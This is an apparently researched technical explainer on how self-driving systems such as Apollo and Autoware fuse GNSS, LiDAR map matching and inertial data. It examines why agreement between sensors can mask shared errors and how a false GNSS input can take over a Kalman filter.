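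The prediction helps RTK determine the number of whole wavelengths between the receiver and each satellite. Each wavelength is about 19 cm, so a position known to within 1 m either way leaves roughly ten possible counts for a satellite, while one known to within 10 cm leaves only one or two. The software feeds the inertial prediction into the RTK calculation as another observation with its own variance. The prediction is especially useful at the end of a tunnel, where LiDAR matching has kept it accurate while the satellites were out of view. The software also compares successive observations to detect cycle slips, which are jumps in the count after a brief loss of signal. If it cannot determine the count, it passes on the less accurate position with a larger uncertainty.

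LiDAR matching searches around the predicted position, and RTK uses that position to choose a wavelength count. This makes both inputs faster and usually more reliable, but they then depend partly on the estimate they are meant to correct, so neither is a fully independent check on the fused position.

### Readings that arrive late

The car keeps moving while the software computes a LiDAR match. At 20 m/s, a match that arrives a tenth of a second late describes a position 2 m behind the car. Readings can also arrive in the wrong order if one sensor's data takes longer to process than another's.

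Apollo handles this with two filters and a buffer, which stores recent states, position readings and IMU data in order of time. One filter processes each new IMU reading at once, so that the driving software always has a current position. The other deals with late readings as follows:

1. It retrieves the stored state for the moment when the sensor took the reading.
2. It updates that state with the reading.
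3. It replays the stored IMU data from that moment to the present, and stops on the way to apply any other reading that belongs in between.
4. It saves the revised states in the buffer and passes the result to the real-time filter.

For a delay of a tenth of a second, this means replaying 20 IMU readings.

### How accurate Apollo's position was

Wan and colleagues tested the system on just over 60 km of road, once with LiDAR and IMU alone and once with GNSS as well. They give the typical error as a root mean square (RMS), the square root of the average squared error.

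| Roads | Inputs | RMS horizontal error | Largest horizontal error | Share of errors under 0.3 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, 48.1 km | LiDAR and IMU | 7.5 cm | 56.0 cm | 99.42% |
| Regular, 48.1 km | LiDAR, IMU and GNSS | 5.4 cm | 55.1 cm | 99.54% |
| Weak GNSS, 10.4 km | LiDAR and IMU | 7.0 cm | 31.5 cm | 99.99% |
| Weak GNSS, 10.4 km | LiDAR, IMU and GNSS | 7.3 cm | 25.8 cm | 100.0% |

An earlier method that matched only reflected intensity had RMS errors of 20.9 cm on the regular roads and 14.3 cm on the others.

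On regular roads, GNSS reduced the typical error by more than a quarter. The error along the road fell from 5.0 to 3.2 cm, and the sideways error fell from 4.5 to 3.6 cm. The largest error barely changed, and about one position in 220 was still more than 0.3 m off, which is a large error on a narrow street.

Where tall buildings or trees weakened the signal, adding GNSS increased the typical error by 3 mm. This difference has no practical importance and may be due to chance, but a filter would also produce it if the stated GNSS uncertainty were a little too small. But the largest error fell by about 6 cm, so even poor satellite data may have helped at the worst moments.

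The remaining 2.1 km ran through tunnels, where the team had no reliable reference and so reported no figures. In open areas the reference was a satellite and inertial solution refined after the drive, so an error common to the reference and the live system would not appear in the results. The test car carried a 64-beam laser scanner and a fairly good IMU, so the figures may not apply to a car with cheaper sensors.

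The benefit of fusion is clearer in some individual scenes than in the averages. In one scene, the map was out of date and LiDAR matching gave a poor position, but RTK kept the fused position accurate.

### Autoware starts with GNSS and continues with the map

Autoware needs a rough position before it can match a scan to the map. By default it takes this from GNSS, and the map-matching module then refines it, according to Autoware's *Localization*. The module tries many candidate positions and headings and keeps the one that fits the map best. The default is 200 candidates, according to *ndt_scan_matcher*, a copy of the module's manual. The module draws the first 100 at random and uses their scores to choose the rest.

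According to the Autoware documentation, the filter does not use the GNSS position once the car is under way. Map matching supplies the absolute position, using the normal distributions transform (NDT). NDT divides the map into cubes, 2 m wide by default, and fits a normal distribution to the laser points in each one. It then adjusts the car's position and orientation in small steps until the points of the new scan fall where these distributions are densest.

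NDT starts from the filter's latest estimate and moves towards a better fit, so it may stop at a poor match before reaching a better one. Apollo's matcher tries every cell in its grid, so it can find a better match elsewhere in the grid.

A separate module combines the turn rate from the gyroscopes with the speed from the wheels. An extended Kalman filter then fuses this motion data with the map match. By default, it makes 50 predictions a second, according to Autoware's *Localization component design*. The filter predicts by assuming that the vehicle continues across a flat surface at its estimated speed and turn rate, then uses the measured speed and turn rate to correct the prediction. Apollo's filter instead uses the inertial data to make the prediction. Autoware's design therefore depends more on tyre grip, but it does not have to add up acceleration twice to obtain distance.

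ROS Index, a catalogue of robotics software, lists version 1.10.0 of the filter, from September 2026. According to its entry, *autoware_ekf_localizer package from autoware_core repo*, the filter allows for late readings, estimates the heading error caused by a sensor mounted at a slight angle, and ignores readings that fail its gate. Because map matches arrive less often than the filter runs, applying a correction all at once could make the estimated position jump, so the filter can split it into several smaller corrections.

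To express the uncertainty of map matching, Apollo calculates a new covariance for each scan, while Autoware by default uses a preset one because its developers have no reliable way to calculate it. The default values in *ndt_scan_matcher* correspond to a standard deviation of 15 cm for position and 1.4° for attitude. The manual describes three ways to estimate the horizontal covariance as the car drives, all off by default. One uses the shape of the matching score around the best position, and the other two test several nearby starting positions.

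With a fixed covariance, the filter assigns every accepted match the same uncertainty, whether the car is in a bare tunnel or on a street full of buildings. The software can still reject a match with a low score, but Autoware's *Urban environment evaluation* reports that in a test in Istanbul, the score stayed acceptable through most of two tunnels where the estimated position was visibly wrong in the direction of the road.

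Users can give GNSS a larger role in three ways:

- An optional module chooses between GNSS and map matching, or passes both to the filter, according to the uncertainty that the satellite receiver states.
- A setting called regularization pulls the map match towards the GNSS position, but only along the road. It is meant for bridges, highways and farm roads, where the scan contains few useful shapes. The manual explains that it is off by default because GNSS is not accurate enough everywhere, and warns that near skyscrapers it can make the match worse.
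- Users can replace NDT with Eagleye, which works out the position from GNSS, the IMU and wheel speed. Autoware's *Localization launch files* describes NDT as the choice of most users.

The default design therefore keeps satellite errors out of the fused position while the car is moving, although a false GNSS position could still disrupt startup. But it also leaves map matching as the car's only source of absolute position. Unlike Apollo, a standard Autoware car cannot fall back on RTK when the map is out of date.

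An older version of Autoware relied even more heavily on LiDAR matching. *Localization Architecture*, a proposal from its developer forum, says version 1.11 used GNSS, IMU and vehicle data only to guess where the matching should begin. The proposal argued that this made Autoware hard to extend to more driving situations, and suggested fusing several sensors with an extended Kalman filter or a particle filter.

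### What Waymo and openpilot disclose about GNSS

Companies that run commercial services publish much less. Waymo, which reports more than 200 million miles of driving, writes that its cars match sensor data to detailed maps "instead of relying solely on external data such as GPS". It cites possible loss of signal strength as a reason. The word "solely" suggests that GPS may still play some part, but Waymo's description does not specify what that part is, how the software weights its inputs, or when it rejects one. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the description how far a false satellite position could move a Waymo car's estimate.

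The developers of openpilot, a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise, have removed GPS from the part of the software that affects steering. *Enhancing live localization using Laika* describes the earlier design, in which one module processed the satellite signals and passed its measurements to the localizer, which fused them with data from the IMU and other sensors. In rare cases, erratic GPS measurements worsened the localizer's estimates, which influence how the system controls the car. The release notes for *commaai/openpilot v0.9.8*, from early 2025, list a localizer "rewritten to remove GPS dependency at runtime".

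Openpilot's developers could remove GPS because its localizer estimates the car's motion and orientation, not its position on a detailed map. The software uses these estimates to calculate quantities such as the car's tilt and the steering wheel's offset from straight ahead. A car that plans its path along mapped lanes still needs an absolute position, so its developers can remove GNSS only if map matching or another source can provide that position without it.

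### Loose and tight coupling

In a loosely coupled design, the satellite receiver works out a position, which the filter treats as a reading. A tightly coupled design instead gives the filter the measured distance to each satellite.

The difference matters most when few satellites are in view. With only three, a loosely coupled filter normally gets no new GNSS reading, because the receiver cannot calculate a position. A tightly coupled filter can still compare each measured distance with the distance it predicts from its estimates of the car's position and the receiver's clock error, so even two satellites narrow down the position a little.

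Tight coupling also lets the filter check each satellite's measurement separately. Suppose a signal reflects off a building and makes one measured distance 50 m too long. A tightly coupled filter can reject that measurement because its innovation is large, and keep the others. In a loosely coupled design, unless the receiver excludes the bad signal itself, the error spreads into the position, and the filter has to accept or reject that position as a whole.

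*GNSS/Multi-Sensor Fusion Using Continuous-Time Factor Graph Optimization for Robust Localization*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), summarizes the evidence on both designs. Loose coupling settles quickly and is very accurate when RTK has found the correct number of wavelengths. Earlier studies found tight coupling more robust in cities. But reflections and blockages in cities also disturb the radio-wave measurements that RTK uses, so tight coupling does not guarantee a good position.

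Wan and colleagues describe Apollo's coupling as loose, and they planned a tight version. The receiver in their test car had its own tightly coupled satellite and inertial solution, but Apollo did not use it, according to Song's *Multi-sensor Fusion based Localization System*, a summary by one of the designers. Apollo's coupling is tighter than textbook loose coupling because its RTK calculation uses the inertial prediction.

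### Particle filters

A Kalman filter represents the car's position as one best estimate and a covariance. This works well when the car is probably near a single place, but badly when it could be in either of two similar places, because the average of the two may be somewhere the car cannot be.

A particle filter represents the car's position with hundreds or thousands of guesses, called particles. At each step it moves every particle by the measured motion plus a little random noise. It then gives more weight to the particles that fit the new reading and replaces the poor ones with copies of the good ones. The particles can gather around several places at once until a later reading shows which is right. An early system by Kümmerle and Burgard, which Wan and colleagues cite, used a particle filter to locate a car on maps with several surface levels.

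The drawback of particle filters is how much computation they need. Covering ten values of one quantity takes ten guesses. With two quantities it takes a hundred, and with all 15 elements of Apollo's state it would take 10¹⁵. Practical filters concentrate their guesses where the car is likely to be, but the number they need still rises steeply with the size of the state.

Apollo uses a related method for only the two horizontal coordinates. Its LiDAR matcher uses a histogram filter, which assigns a probability to each cell of a grid instead of using scattered particles, and can represent several peaks. The software reduces this grid to one position and one covariance before passing them to the Kalman filter. A large covariance can indicate that the match was ambiguous, but it doesn't give the location of the other likely position.

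### Factor graphs

A factor graph keeps a series of past states and adjusts them together. Each reading, and each stretch of measured motion between two states, becomes a factor that links the states it concerns. The software looks for the states that minimize

Σ eᵢᵀ Rᵢ⁻¹ eᵢ

where eᵢ is the mismatch between factor i and the proposed states, and Rᵢ is that factor's covariance. For the sideways position in the earlier worked example, the sum is x²/0.01 + (x − 0.05)²/0.01 + (x + 0.10)²/0.04. It is smallest at x = 0.011 m, the same answer that the Kalman filter gave.

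The two methods agree in this case because the equations are linear and there is only one state, but they can differ when the equations are nonlinear. An extended Kalman filter makes its straight-line approximation once for each update and does not correct it later if the estimate was poor. A factor graph recalculates this approximation each time it improves its estimate of the past states. Apollo's buffer also lets the software return to earlier times, but only to insert late readings.

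A factor graph can also change how much weight it gives old readings. Many versions replace the squared mismatch with a function that grows more slowly for large values, so a reading far from the rest affects the result less. If later evidence shows that an accepted reading was an outlier, the software can then reduce its influence. This works best when bad readings are a minority.

Most of these systems add a new state only when a primary sensor, often the LiDAR, delivers data. If that sensor fails, readings from the others may not enter the graph in time. Zhang and colleagues instead add states at fixed times and use a model of smooth motion to fill in the position between them, so each sensor can contribute independently. On a 17 km route through Aachen, their tightly coupled version had an average horizontal error of 0.48 m, about nine times Apollo's typical error on regular roads. The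 two figures are not directly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues used LiDAR to track movement from scan to scan, without a stored map of the route, and included streets with badly disturbed satellite signals.

In Cologne, Zhang and colleagues' system kept a good estimate through an area where LIO-SAM, a well-known LiDAR-based method, failed in a tunnel. Because LIO-SAM also uses a factor graph, this result supports their way of building the graph but does not test graphs against Kalman filters. They cite two earlier studies, one their own, in which factor graphs generally gave more precise and smoother paths than Kalman filters.

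Shen and colleagues' survey of 2018 and 2019 found Kalman filters in 14 of 18 papers. Factor graphs have since become more common in research. Zhang and colleagues describe dozens of systems that use them but do not measure what share of the field has changed. Driving software such as Autoware's 2026 release and openpilot still uses Kalman filters. They suit a car's computer because each update takes a small, predictable amount of computation, whereas a factor graph repeatedly solves for many states at once.

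## Why agreement between sensors does not prove the position right

Many engineers expect fusion to expose a faulty or spoofed satellite position because it will clash with the map match. The gate will then reject it, and the good inputs will keep the estimate accurate. According to Shen and colleagues, researchers generally believed that this could defeat GPS spoofing in practice. Their tests of Apollo's filter partly support the belief. Even in a search for the worst possible effect, 71% of the results moved the fused position by less than 50 cm. That is too little to push a car off the road, although it can exceed the 0.29 m that Reid and colleagues allow on local streets.

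The argument rests on five premises:

1. The inputs are independent, so a fault in one leaves the others correct.
2. A false input differs from the others by more than the gate allows.
3. The stated uncertainties match the true errors.
4. The fused position is a fair reference for testing each new reading.
5. The input that the filter rejects is the false one.

All five often hold in ordinary driving, but any of them can fail without raising an alarm.

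### The inputs are not fully independent

Satellite signals and laser reflections have little in common physically. A tower that reflects a satellite signal does not alter the laser scan, and new asphalt changes the laser reflections but not the satellite signal. Fusion therefore copes well with many everyday faults, such as an outdated map or a blocked sky.

The software, however, connects the inputs. In Apollo, both RTK and map matching use the filter's prediction, which Wan and colleagues describe as constrained by LiDAR, GNSS or both. A wrong map match can therefore shift the prediction and lead RTK to a wavelength count that fits the shifted position. The RTK position would then seem to confirm the map match. GNSS can influence map matching in the same way. The effect is limited because RTK also relies on its satellite observations. Map matching can also still find the true position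 if the matcher's grid includes it and the match there is clear.

Autoware has a similar loop, because its scan matcher starts from the filter's position and the filter then fuses the result.

A match that starts from a bad guess can hide the error in that guess. *On the Covariance of ICP-based Scan-matching Techniques* (2014) describes how iterative closest point (ICP), a related method that repeatedly pairs nearby points in two scans and realigns them, can settle on a wrong match if the scans start too far apart. The result may lie close to the wrong guess and appear to confirm it. The match depends more directly on GNSS if users turn on Autoware's optional regularization, because *ndt_scan_matcher* then takes the GNSS position as an input. The match and GNSS will then agree partly because GNSS helped to produce the match.

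Two position estimates may also use the same measurements. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels*, drove 21.8 km in Hong Kong and calculated the car's position in two ways. One used satellite signals alone, without RTK, and the other fused them with IMU data in a factor graph. The average errors were almost identical:

| Method | East | North | Up |
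|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites alone | 2.60 m | 6.99 m | 5.76 m |
| Satellites and IMU | 2.65 m | 7.21 m | 5.26 m |

On average, the two positions were 0.23 m apart horizontally, but both were about 7.5 m from the true position. The likely cause is a slowly varying error in the measured distances to the satellites, such as a delay in the upper atmosphere that the receiver's model did not fully remove. Hu and colleagues use the comparison between the two positions only as an extra warning, because both depend on the same satellite data.

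Comparing two position estimates does not reveal an error they share. If their errors are e₁ + c and e₂ + c, the estimates differ by e₁ − e₂, so the shared part c cancels. In *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry*, Rønning, Saqib and Wąsowski (2026) name a common map, sensor or calibration as possible sources of shared error.

### A false input can stay inside the gate

An innocent mistake can produce an offset that passes the gate. If a surveyor records an RTK reference station's position 0.30 m too far to the right, relative to the direction of travel, every corrected GNSS position is shifted by the same amount, because RTK calculates the car's position relative to that station. The satellite observations still agree with each other, and the stated GNSS variance does not rise.

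Map matching gives the correct position. If the software takes a variance-weighted average of the two, the weight of GNSS is

w = Rₘ / (Rₘ + R_g)

where Rₘ is the variance of map matching and R_g is the variance of GNSS. The average moves by w × 0.30 m. The gate's test value for the disagreement is 0.30² / (Rₘ + R_g). With a GNSS variance of 0.04 m², the results are:

| Map-matching variance | Weight of GNSS | Shift of the average | Test value (limit 3.841) |
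|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 m² | 0.2 | 0.06 m | 1.80 |
| 0.16 m² | 0.8 | 0.24 m | 0.45 |

The false position passes the gate in both cases. When map matching is less certain, the estimate shifts four times as far, even though the test value is only a quarter as large. This happens because a larger stated uncertainty makes the 0.30 m gap less unusual and also gives GNSS more weight. The resulting 0.24 m error uses up most of the 0.29 m bound for local streets.

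The variance of the average does not reveal the problem. Its square root is 0.09 m in the first case and 0.18 m in the second, whether or not the surveyor made a mistake.

A gate with a threshold low enough to reject a disagreement of 0.30 m would also reject about 18% of good readings in the first case and about half in the second. Passing the gate therefore means only that two positions differ by no more than their stated uncertainties can explain.

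With a lasting offset, the difference between the two inputs averages 0.30 m instead of zero. Monitors that combine evidence from many readings can use this to detect the offset, but the gate checks each reading separately.

Some shared offsets are harmless. If the surveyors had used the same misplaced station to position the map, GNSS and map matching would agree. The car would still stay in its lane, because it steers by its position relative to the map and the mapped lanes would have the same 0.30 m error.

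### Stated uncertainties can be far too small

The filter gives too much weight to an input whose stated uncertainty is too small, and it may reject correct readings if the uncertainty it assigns to its own position estimate is too small.

Rønning and colleagues tested four filters for LiDAR odometry, which tracks movement from scan to scan without a prebuilt map. They used 67 recordings, 12 from places with many distinct shapes and 55 from places chosen to be difficult. The reported variances were 100 to 10 million times too small. The region that should have contained the true position 90% of the time almost never did. In the worst case, a filter in an urban tunnel reported an uncertainty of centimetres while its position was wrong by kilometres.

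The filters can understate their position error because they treat the errors in individual laser points as independent. In one recording, a filter matched about 5,700 points per scan. With independent errors, averaging them would give a standard deviation of 0.7 mm in each direction, but the actual error was about 6 cm. A calibration mistake, a timing error or drift in the map that the filter builds displaces all the points together, so using more points does not reduce the resulting error. The filters also calculate the covariance from the number and directions of the matched surfaces and a preset noise value, so a poor fit between the points and those surfaces does not change it.

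These results do not show that the map matchers in self-driving cars are equally overconfident. All four filters are the same basic type, and Rønning and colleagues did not test matching against a prebuilt map. Autoware assumes far more error by default, with a standard deviation of 15 cm rather than 0.7 mm. Wan and colleagues found that the covariance Apollo calculates for each match was consistent with the true errors in the scenes they examined.

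The Hong Kong drive shows the same problem with satellite data. If the covariance had been right, at most 0.27% of the horizontal errors would have exceeded three standard deviations, but 79.2% did. Hu and colleagues explain that the covariance cannot represent a slowly changing common offset.

Better estimates of uncertainty can help. *Towards Robust LiDAR Localization* trains a neural network to predict the covariance of a match from a single scan. A Kalman filter that used these predictions was more accurate than one that used fixed values or simple rules. *Overbounding GNSS/INS Integration with Unknown Gauss-Markov Error Parameters* (2020) describes a filter for satellite and inertial data that guarantees an upper limit on the error variance, even when engineers know only roughly how strongly successive errors are related. The paper tests the filter on a simulated aircraft landing approach.

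Engineers can also allow for offsets explicitly. Hu and colleagues assumed that each measured satellite distance might have a steady error of up to 2 m, and calculated a protection level, which is a bound that the position error should exceed only with a very small, stated probability. On the 21.8 km drive, the error stayed within the bound at all 1,310 moments for which the system gave one. But the horizontal bound averaged 12.9 m, and 26.0 m on a second drive among tall buildings, which is too wide to show that a car is in its lane. Because the errors changed slowly, the 1,310 horizontal results also provide only about as much evidence as 24 independent ones, far too few to confirm a risk of one in ten million.

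### The fused position already contains part of the error

In the second case of the reference-station example, the average is 0.24 m from the true position, where the correct map match lies, but only 0.06 m from the false GNSS position. A test that used this average as its reference would make the false input look more accurate than the correct one. In the extreme case, which Shen and colleagues call the take-over effect, one input dominates the filter and the gate rejects correct inputs.

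Errors that grow slowly are hard to detect for a similar reason. The gate compares each reading with a prediction that depends partly on earlier readings from the same source. A sudden jump appears in full in the innovation, but when an error grows gradually, the filter has already absorbed much of it and the innovation contains only the rest. The filter's estimate of the vehicle's velocity or of a sensor bias may also shift to match the steady growth, so that the next prediction includes it.

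Aviation engineers have studied this problem since the 1990s, because faults such as a drifting satellite clock can cause errors that grow slowly. In *A Performance Analysis of a Tightly Coupled GPS/Inertial System*, Lee and O'Laughlin simulated an aircraft that combined GPS with inertial sensors. They made the measured distance to one satellite drift at 0.1 to 2 m/s and removed other satellites so that fewer measurements could contradict the faulty one. The filter processed data averaged over 2.5 minutes.

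At 2 m/s, the innovation grew well beyond its expected range. At 0.2 m/s or less, it did not rise much above one or two standard deviations, even though the simulation included no random noise. A test of single innovations would therefore have missed the slower errors.

Two other methods detected them. One averaged the innovations over periods of up to 30 minutes. The other ran several extra filters, each without one of the satellites, and compared their positions with that of the full filter. Both methods took about 25 minutes to detect a drift of 0.1 m/s and about 10 minutes to detect a drift of 0.5 m/s. By then, the errors in the measured distance had reached roughly 150 m and 300 m, respectively.

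Such delays may be acceptable for an aircraft, since the limit on horizontal position error was 555 m for the type of approach that Lee and O'Laughlin considered. A car may leave its lane with a position error of 0.3 m. The rates and times in their study depend on the aircraft system they simulated and do not apply to a car's filter, but single-reading tests fail in a car for the same reason.

Lee and O'Laughlin point out that an error that grows more slowly takes longer to become dangerous, which gives GPS operators more time to find a faulty satellite. This is less reassuring for cars, because their margin for error is much smaller and GPS operators would not detect a local fault such as a badly surveyed reference station.

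Factor graphs have the same difficulty. When Hu and colleagues added a sudden 60 m error to one satellite's measured distance, an early test removed the measurement. When they made the error grow gradually, the main check reached only 73% of its threshold, although a separate test failed at one moment. The protection level covered the position error throughout, but they caution that a single test cannot prove it always will.

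The main check compares the normal position with one calculated without the suspect satellite's latest measurement. That satellite's older measurements remain in the 15-second window of data or in the summary of everything before it. If they contain the same fault, both positions include part of the error, and the difference between them is too small. A fair comparison would need a second position that excludes the satellite's past measurements as well as its latest one.

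Leaving out an input works only if enough other data remain. As Bhatti points out in *Improved integrity algorithms for integrated GPS/INS systems*, receivers that check their own satellite signals do so by testing whether the data are consistent. They therefore need more measurements than the position calculation requires.

### A conflict does not show which input is wrong

Detecting a fault means finding out that some input is wrong, and identifying it means finding out which one. Suppose the position estimates from GNSS and map matching are 2 m apart, and each has a standard deviation of 0.1 m. At least one of them is almost certainly wrong, but the distance between them can't show which, because it would be the same in either case.

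The gate does not resolve this, because it may reject a correct GNSS position if the estimate has followed an outdated map. Hu and colleagues say their gate tests for consistency but does not identify which sensor is responsible for a mismatch. They also warn that removing suspect measurements one at a time can remove a good one when reflections disturb several satellite signals at once. Standard aviation methods add the chance of such a mistake to the calculated risk, but Hu and colleagues' system does not yet do so.

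Rønning and colleagues prove a similar limit for stated uncertainties. If two estimators disagree by more than their covariances allow, and their errors do not tend to go in opposite directions, at least one of them is overconfident. The test cannot determine which one, and it is inconclusive if they agree. When they compared three of their filters with one another in the easier places, the variances appeared to be at least 180 to 330 times too small. Comparison with a surveyed reference gave factors of about 570 to 14,000. Errors shared by the filters may explain the gap, though errors in the reference could also contribute.

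More sources make it possible to identify a false sensor. In *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015) consider three sensors measuring the same quantity, one of which may be false. Without noise, the two good sensors would agree exactly and outvote the false one. Noise makes all three differ slightly, so a single set of readings is not enough. Their method runs a Kalman filter on each pair and looks for a pair whose readings stay consistent with its own filter over a long period. They also simulated five sensors, two of them false, and ran a filter on each of the ten groups of three. Only the group with no false sensor passed the consistency check.

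*Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) gives the general condition for recovering the true state of a linear system without noise when a fixed set of up to s sensors may give arbitrary false readings. Recovery is always possible if and only if the system remains observable after any 2s sensors are removed, meaning that the remaining sensors' readings over time still determine the state.

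The number is 2s because two different explanations may each require s sensors to be false. Suppose two states fit the same readings, one if the sensors in group A are false and the other if those in group B are false. Under both explanations, the sensors outside these groups are correct, so their readings must fit both states. If those sensors are enough to determine the state, the two states must be the same. Otherwise, false readings can exist that fit two states equally well, and no calculation can determine which is true. Recovery therefore cannot be guaranteed once half or more of the sensors are false.

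Mishra and colleagues connect this result with codes that correct errors in transmitted data. If a system remains observable after losing any θ sensors, it can detect up to θ false ones but correct only fewer than (θ + 1)/2. For sources that can each determine the position alone, θ is one less than their number:

| Independent sources of position | False sources it can always detect | False sources it can always correct |
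|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |

A car with GNSS and map matching is in the first row of the table, because the IMU measures only motion and does not count as a third source. The IMU can help identify an input that jumps by 2 m when the car has not moved sideways, but it cannot show which of two steady positions is correct. A camera that detects lane lines can help with the sideways position if the software has already identified which lane the car is in. Sources that depend on one another also count for less than the table suggests.

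Noise weakens the guarantee. Mishra and colleagues show that, under the same 2s condition and with a long enough record, their method is about as accurate as a filter that uses only the least informative group of sensors that could remain after the false ones are removed. The method may miss some false readings, but the guarantee limits how much they can worsen the estimate.

The limit of one half applies to methods that must work for any false readings. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) presents two methods that can recover the state even when half or more of the sensors give false readings, if further conditions hold. It concludes that false readings that defeat these methods are very hard to produce. With only two sources of position, however, a constant offset in one is enough to make it unclear which is right. In the reference-station example, GNSS and map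 matching give two parallel paths 0.30 m apart, and the car could have driven either.

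## How one false input can come to dominate the filter

Fusion normally protects against a false input. The main exception is the take-over effect, in which one input dominates the filter and the gate rejects correct inputs. Shen and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, found this effect in 2020 in the filter that Baidu releases as part of Apollo.

### Fusion usually keeps the error small

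Baidu releases the filter only as a compiled program, so outsiders cannot calculate the worst possible input from its exact equations. Shen and colleagues searched for it instead. For each GNSS position in recorded sensor data, they tried a range of errors and kept the one that moved the fused position furthest sideways. They repeated this for many short windows of the drive. The results should be close to the largest sideways error that false GNSS positions could cause in each window, but choosing one reading at a time does not guarantee the maximum.

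The researchers used two recordings. One came from a real four-minute drive in Sunnyvale, California. The other simulated a car travelling along a straight road at a steady 45 mph, with no errors in the map matches or IMU readings.

| Largest sideways error found in a window | Real recording | Noise-free recording |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.895 m | 76% of windows | All windows |
| Above 0.076 m | 90.3% of windows | None |
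| Above 2 m | 14% of windows | None |

An error of 0.895 m is enough to bring the car to the outer edge of the shoulder on a narrow local road. In three quarters of the real windows, even the worst inputs the search found did not move the car that far. The noise-free maximum of 0.076 m is about a quarter of the 0.29 m that Reid and colleagues allow on local streets.

This is because the gate limited the effect of the first false GNSS reading to at most 6 cm, and Apollo then processed five map matches before the next GNSS reading arrived. Those matches pulled the estimate back towards the true position, so almost no error was left for the next false reading to add to.

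Shen and colleagues also tried random GNSS errors on the real recording. On average, only 3.7% of runs produced an error large enough to take the car off the road, and 0.2% one large enough to put it in the wrong lane. So a filter of this kind tolerates most false positions well, including many with large errors.

### How GNSS takes over

In the windows where the error passed 2 m, it grew roughly exponentially, with each false reading adding more than the one before.

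To interpret this pattern, Shen and colleagues reran the noise-free recording without map matches, so that GNSS was the only source of absolute position. The error grew in much the same way. During a take-over, then, the filter behaved as if it had no map matching, even though the LiDAR was still working. According to the logs, this was because the map matches failed the gate's test in the later part of these windows and could no longer correct the estimate.

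A gate can reject a correct position when the prediction is wrong. Suppose the predicted position and the map match each have a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The gate accepts a map match within 1.96 × √(0.01 + 0.01) = 0.28 m of the prediction. If false readings have moved the prediction 0.4 m from the truth, a correct map match is about 0.4 m from the prediction, so the gate rejects it but accepts a false GNSS position close to the prediction.

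The filter cannot directly detect that this has happened, because an accepted false reading reduces its computed uncertainty just as a true one would. This lower uncertainty can keep the gate too narrow to readmit the map matches.

A filter can also reject good readings even when nobody is interfering with it. *Kalman Filtering with Uncertain and Asynchronous Measurement Epochs* describes how a delay can make the filter discard an otherwise accurate measurement if the vehicle's motion is changing quickly. If the filter instead keeps accepting late measurements, errors can build up until its estimate diverges from the truth.

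Sensors other than GNSS can also dominate. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor weaknesses, describes a similar problem in systems that work out a device's tilt from a gyroscope, an accelerometer and a magnetometer. False signals to the sensor with the most influence can distort the combined result.

### Why low confidence makes a take-over possible

Shen and colleagues conclude that take-overs happen when both the filter's own estimate and the positions from map matching are uncertain. Each kind of uncertainty weakens a different protection against a false input.

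When the filter's computed uncertainty in its estimate is high, its gain rises and its gate widens, so a false GNSS position can move the estimate further.

When map matching reports a high uncertainty, the filter still accepts its positions but corrects the estimate less. For example, a false reading might move the estimate by 6 cm, leaving it with a standard deviation of 10 cm, before five correct map matches follow. If each match also has a standard deviation of 10 cm, the five together get five sixths of the weight, and 1 cm of the error remains. If each has a standard deviation of 40 cm, they get only about a quarter of the weight, and 4.6 cm remains. (This calculation leaves out the uncertainty that the car's motion adds between matches.) The next false reading can then add to the remaining error.

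High map-matching uncertainty widens the gate, so it does not by itself cause the filter to reject a match. In this example, the gate accepts matches within 0.28 m of the estimate when their standard deviation is 10 cm, and within 0.81 m when it is 40 cm. A take-over can therefore begin while the filter is still accepting every map match, with rejection starting only once the error outgrows the gate. By the same formula, the filter might also start rejecting matches just as they become reliable again, because the gate narrows. If the estimate is 0.5 m off, an accurate match would fall within the 0.81 m limit but outside the 0.28 m one.

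In ordinary driving, the filter can reasonably rely more on GNSS when map matching is poor. Shen and colleagues trace the periods of low confidence to ordinary inaccuracies in LiDAR matching and noise in the GNSS signal. Both were large enough to make take-overs possible even with the high-end sensors on Baidu's test car. The artificial recording had neither problem and showed no take-overs, which fits this explanation.

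### The evidence for the two causes

The Kalman filter equations suggested four factors that might affect the size of the error, apart from the false positions themselves:

- the filter's uncertainty about its own estimate at the start
- the stated uncertainty of map matching
- the distance between the map match and the position the filter would have given without interference
- the motion measured by the IMU

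Shen and colleagues first varied each factor in the noise-free recording. More uncertainty in the filter's estimate led to a larger error, and so did more uncertainty in map matching, although the effect of map-matching uncertainty levelled off at high values.

The distance between the map match and the filter's position had a less regular effect. A small distance helped correct the error, but a larger one changed the estimated velocity so much that the filter overshot to the other side. At still larger distances, the gate rejected the map matches and the error grew again. Changes in the IMU readings also affected the error.

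They then returned to the real recording to test which factors were associated with take-overs. They fitted an exponential curve to the error in each window, counted a window as a take-over if the growth rate exceeded a set threshold, and applied two statistical tests.

| Factor | Correlation (p-value) | Odds ratio (p-value) |
|---|---|---|
| Filter's own uncertainty | 0.42 (2 × 10⁻¹⁰) | 21.1 (9 × 10⁻⁶) |
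| Map-matching uncertainty | 0.44 (4 × 10⁻¹¹) | 11.8 (5 × 10⁻⁸) |
| Distance between map match and filter | 0.12 (0.08) | 5.9 (0.0003) |
| Motion measured by the IMU | 0.01 (0.86) | 2.0 (0.11) |

A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The odds ratio compares the odds of a take-over when a factor is high with the odds when it is low. The p-value is the chance of seeing a relationship at least this strong if none exists.

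Only the two uncertainties were statistically significant in both tests. Their odds ratios were well above 9, the level that Shen and colleagues treat as strong, but their correlations were slightly below the corresponding level of 0.5. Each alone explains just under a fifth of the variation in whether a take-over happens, which leaves much of that variation unexplained.

The p-values also make the evidence look stronger than it is. They imply about 200 windows, but the recording contains only about 250 GNSS readings, so neighbouring windows must share many readings, yet the tests treat them as independent. The windows also all come from one four-minute drive, in which a few difficult stretches of road could produce most of the take-overs.

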